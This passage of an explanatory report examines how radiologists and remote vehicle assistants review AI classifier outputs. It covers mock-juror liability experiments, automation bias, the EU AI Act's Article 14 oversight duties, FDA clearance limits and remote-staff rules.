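
Inserted cases take time to read and can distort what they measure. If too many show cancer, readers will be more alert than in normal work, and a reader who recognizes an old image may treat it differently. The service must also remove the inserted cases before anyone contacts a patient.

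### What could carry over to vehicle review?

Reading the case before seeing the classifier's label is the easiest measure to transfer to crash review, because analysts work after the event and have time to label the video first. Betschinske and Peters used this order with their three engineers, but had no comparison group that saw the classifier's label first.

Inserted cases would also work for collisions, because damage can establish that two vehicles touched. They are less useful for near misses, where the "known" answer is only a panel's opinion. For remote assistance, a company could send agents recordings of school buses, some with active signals and some without, between live requests. The recordings would have to look like real requests but not be connected to a moving vehicle. The company could then measure its agents' error rate on a rare and dangerous question without waiting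 for an incident.

Delays and second opinions are affordable only while the vehicle can safely stand still.

None of the vehicle studies described so far tested whether heatmaps, required reasons or training help people catch a wrong label. Marked regions may be riskier here than in medical imaging, because a box around a detected car draws attention to something the software has already found, while the most serious error may be a person it never detected.

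## How do law and liability push reviewers towards deferring or overriding?

A radiologist is much more likely to be sued for rejecting a correct AI flag than for accepting a false one. If a rejected flag led to a lawsuit, the court would already know that the patient was ill and that the software had flagged the illness. In both the United States and Germany, a patient must generally prove that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A patient whose extra tests find nothing may have been anxious for a few weeks, but rarely has an injury serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

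Patients' claims fit this pattern. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland, cites a UK review in which most claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis.

### The same mistake, with and without a flag

Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers have tested jurors' reactions with hypothetical cases. Michael Bernstein's team published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public judged two lawsuits. One was against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other was against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

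The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. The others described an AI that had or hadn't detected the abnormality, and some also gave its error rates. These are results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
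| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed every time, but was about one and a half times as likely to lose the case if the AI had found it as if the AI had missed it too. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect".

Jurors may be reasonable to treat a rejected warning as a sign of carelessness. But how careless the rejection was depends on how often such warnings are false, and jurors see only one warning, which was true. The NHS arbitrators described earlier were right in 96% of the 2,400 cases where they overruled the classifier, but only the 93 women whose cases they got wrong could have had a reason to sue.

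Error rates provide some of the missing context, and Bernstein reports that learning them also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI. In a screening case, the defence could tell jurors that eight in nine of the classifier's flags are false. Real jurors also hear opposing experts and discuss the case together, which could strengthen or weaken all these effects.

### Legal protection from reading first

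The team's next experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

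Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after a single reading and in 74 of 140 (53%) after two. They may have credited the radiologist for the extra effort or for forming an independent opinion, but the experiment can't show which.

Double reading may do little for patients, even if it protects radiologists legally. In the earlier experiments on reading order, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion did little to guard against wrong suggestions, and in one of them radiologists rarely revised their first answers. A hospital that adopted double reading for legal reasons could therefore end up with radiologists who are easier to defend in court but reject more correct flags.

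### The pull towards accepting flags

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird describes the incentive to defer: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then face unnecessary tests and worry.

Suppose a screening service considers a missed cancer as bad as 50 false alarms. By the threshold formula, a recall is then worthwhile above a 2.0% probability of cancer. A reader who fears a lawsuit might consider a miss after a flag as bad as 75 false alarms, which lowers the threshold to 1.3%. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, a woman had a 1.4% probability of cancer if the model flagged her and the reader saw nothing. The service would want the reader to override the flag, but the worried reader would recall her. If readers recalled every such woman, the added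 harm would equal about 1,500 false alarms per 100,000 women screened.

The same pressure could help where reviewers give a good model too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did. But it doesn't depend on the model's quality, because a radiologist has as much reason to fear rejecting a correct flag from a poor classifier as from an excellent one.

Fear of lawsuits may have a larger effect in clinics than in experiments. When Bernstein and colleagues tested whether keeping the AI's result on file affected radiologists, the participants knew they faced no real legal consequences. The researchers call this an important limitation.

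The law pushes reviewers less strongly on images the software leaves unmarked. A reader who reports something the software missed risks little, because a false alarm rarely leads to a claim. But a reader who misses a cancer that the software also missed may be easier to defend, especially if jurors learn how rarely the software's negative results are wrong. That slightly weakens the incentive to search unmarked images carefully.

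### When the doctor follows bad advice

Doctors can also face a lawsuit for accepting a wrong output. Tacconelli and colleagues tested how people judge doctors' responses to AI advice, using a case about chemotherapy rather than imaging. A hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

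| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint. The researchers included German physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

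A fair comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. When both gave the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who had accepted standard advice 0.42 points higher than one who had rejected non-standard advice. The gap was the same when both gave the non-standard dose. In all three groups, doctors got higher ratings when the AI had agreed with them, although two of the six gaps could easily be due to chance.

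The results for Americans repeat the pattern that *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found among 2,000 US adults. Following the AI therefore seems to give a doctor some protection even when the patient is harmed. That protection may be weaker in a real trial, where an expert could point out that the error was visible on the scan. A radiologist who accepts an AI's false report of a blood clot could also cause a serious injury, because the blood thinners used to treat clots can cause dangerous bleeding.

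*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom didn't know how documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice would affect their liability. This uncertainty could discourage hospitals from keeping the detailed logs that would show which overrides were right.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

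The European Union's AI Act regulates the conditions of review before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
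- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A viewer that made a radiologist accept every flag before finishing a report would clearly conflict with the fourth requirement. It is less clear whether a screen that draws boxes but shows no scores meets the third.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that suppliers can't control all the causes of automation bias. A supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads. Article 26 of the Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that hospitals should also have a duty to address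 it.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A supplier might treat it as a requirement to print a warning, and a single wrong decision can't prove that a reviewer was biased. An expert witness could look for signs such as implausibly short reading times.

Article 14 doesn't mention automation neglect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers could therefore have an incentive to encourage people to correct outputs too often. A general warning about over-reliance could also worsen the decisions of reviewers who already give a model too little weight.

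Makers of imaging classifiers don't have to comply until 2 August 2028, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for AI in medical devices by a year. The requirements will cover most diagnostic imaging software, because it needs an outside assessment before sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

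Some classifiers may be exempt for longer. A supplier that sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit Article 14 in those areas. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

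### What US clearance leaves to the radiologist

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shapes the radiologist's role by deciding which uses to clear a product for. The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists four types of software in its comments on a petition to the FDA.

| Type | What the software does | What the radiologist still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts staff to scans that may be urgent | Reads every scan, including those without an alert |
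| Detection | Marks areas that may show disease | Reviews the whole image and judges each mark |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a finding, such as how suspicious a lump looks | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and assesses them | Reviews the whole image and makes the final decision |

The FDA describes detection software as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. The description also excludes triage and recommending a diagnosis. A hospital that used this software to clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them would exceed its intended use, which could be hard to defend in court.

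The FDA kept these distinctions in 2026. The software company Harrison.ai had asked it to let manufacturers with an earlier clearance sell certain new radiology products without premarket review. The agency refused on 1 April, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also refused to treat detection and diagnosis tools as interchangeable, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

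FDA guidance issued in January 2026 excluded some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. But software that analyses images directly still counts as a device, the researcher Bill Lotter explains in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The guidance did not permit the strategy in the Spanish trial, where software would clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist.

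### Rules for remote staff

Lawmakers have focused more on who remote staff are and where they work than on how they should give advice. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the main provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act, a US transport bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles such as trucks. Despite the title, the bill had passed only a House committee, by 62 votes to 2, as of mid-June 2026.

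The bill would require remote drivers to have the same qualifications and licences as other commercial drivers, and would count time spent monitoring a vehicle towards their limit on driving hours. An expert committee would recommend how many vehicles one person can safely be responsible for. The bill would also require "all remote assistants" to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

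Limits on hours and on the number of vehicles could give staff more time and attention for each decision. The location rule seems less useful, since the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan. The bill covers commercial vehicles, so it also wouldn't apply to ordinary robotaxis. The SELF DRIVE Act, a broader bill on driverless vehicles, passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

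California holds the company responsible for traffic violations. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). An officer therefore doesn't need to know whether the software or a remote agent made the mistake. The state can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

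The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also places responsibility on companies. It provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and leaves many of the operators' detailed duties to later regulations.

### Who pays when a vehicle follows wrong advice?

If one company supplies the driving system and employs the agent, an injured person can usually claim against that company for a mistake by either, because employers are generally liable for what employees do at work. How fault is divided between the system and the agent matters more when a separate contractor employs the agent.

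Suppose a jury blames the contractor for 70% of a $100,000 injury and the vehicle company for 30%, and the contractor can't pay. In US states that apply proportionate liability, the victim would receive only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could recover the full $100,000 from the vehicle company, which would give the company a stronger reason to check the contractor's training and error rates.

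Companies also have reasons to want their agents to respond quickly. California requires them to report stuck vehicles as well as collisions, so an agent who always tells the vehicle to wait creates more incidents to report. This pressure could offset the fear of approving a dangerous manoeuvre, but it could also push agents to answer before they understand the scene.

### A reviewer who is there to take the blame

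Some critics argue that a reviewer who lacks the time or information to override a system is there only to take the blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

An experiment on generative AI gives the objection some support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the blame for harms such as a scam that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Where participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to its user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. A radiologist is in a similar position to the user, although none of the scenarios involved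 medical images.

Article 14 wouldn't fully answer the objection. It would let a radiologist disregard an output, but that is little help to someone with too many scans to read. The conditions of review can also cause the error. In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, readers typically missed most of the cancers that the tool left unmarked when they worked with it, but not when they worked without it. A reader who missed one of those cancers in a clinic would have made the same mistake as most trained colleagues using the same tool.

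One reason to keep reviewers responsible is that many of them correct errors. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers removed about half of the false alarms raised by the AI and by human readers. People who expect to answer for a decision may also check it more carefully. If reviewers had no liability, some patients might have nobody to claim against, because as of 2020 UK and Irish courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

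Negligence law already allows a compromise, because its standard is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same circumstances. A hospital or vehicle company could measure this by giving other reviewers the same kind of case, with the same screen and time limit. If most of them also made the mistake, the organisation that set those conditions should bear most of the blame. If nearly all of them avoided it, the individual reviewer's mistake is harder to excuse.

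By this standard, Cruise's remote agents weren't to blame for the car's decision to pull over, because they had no time to prevent it. The Austin agent's responsibility is harder to judge until investigators establish what the agent could see and how long the agent had to answer.
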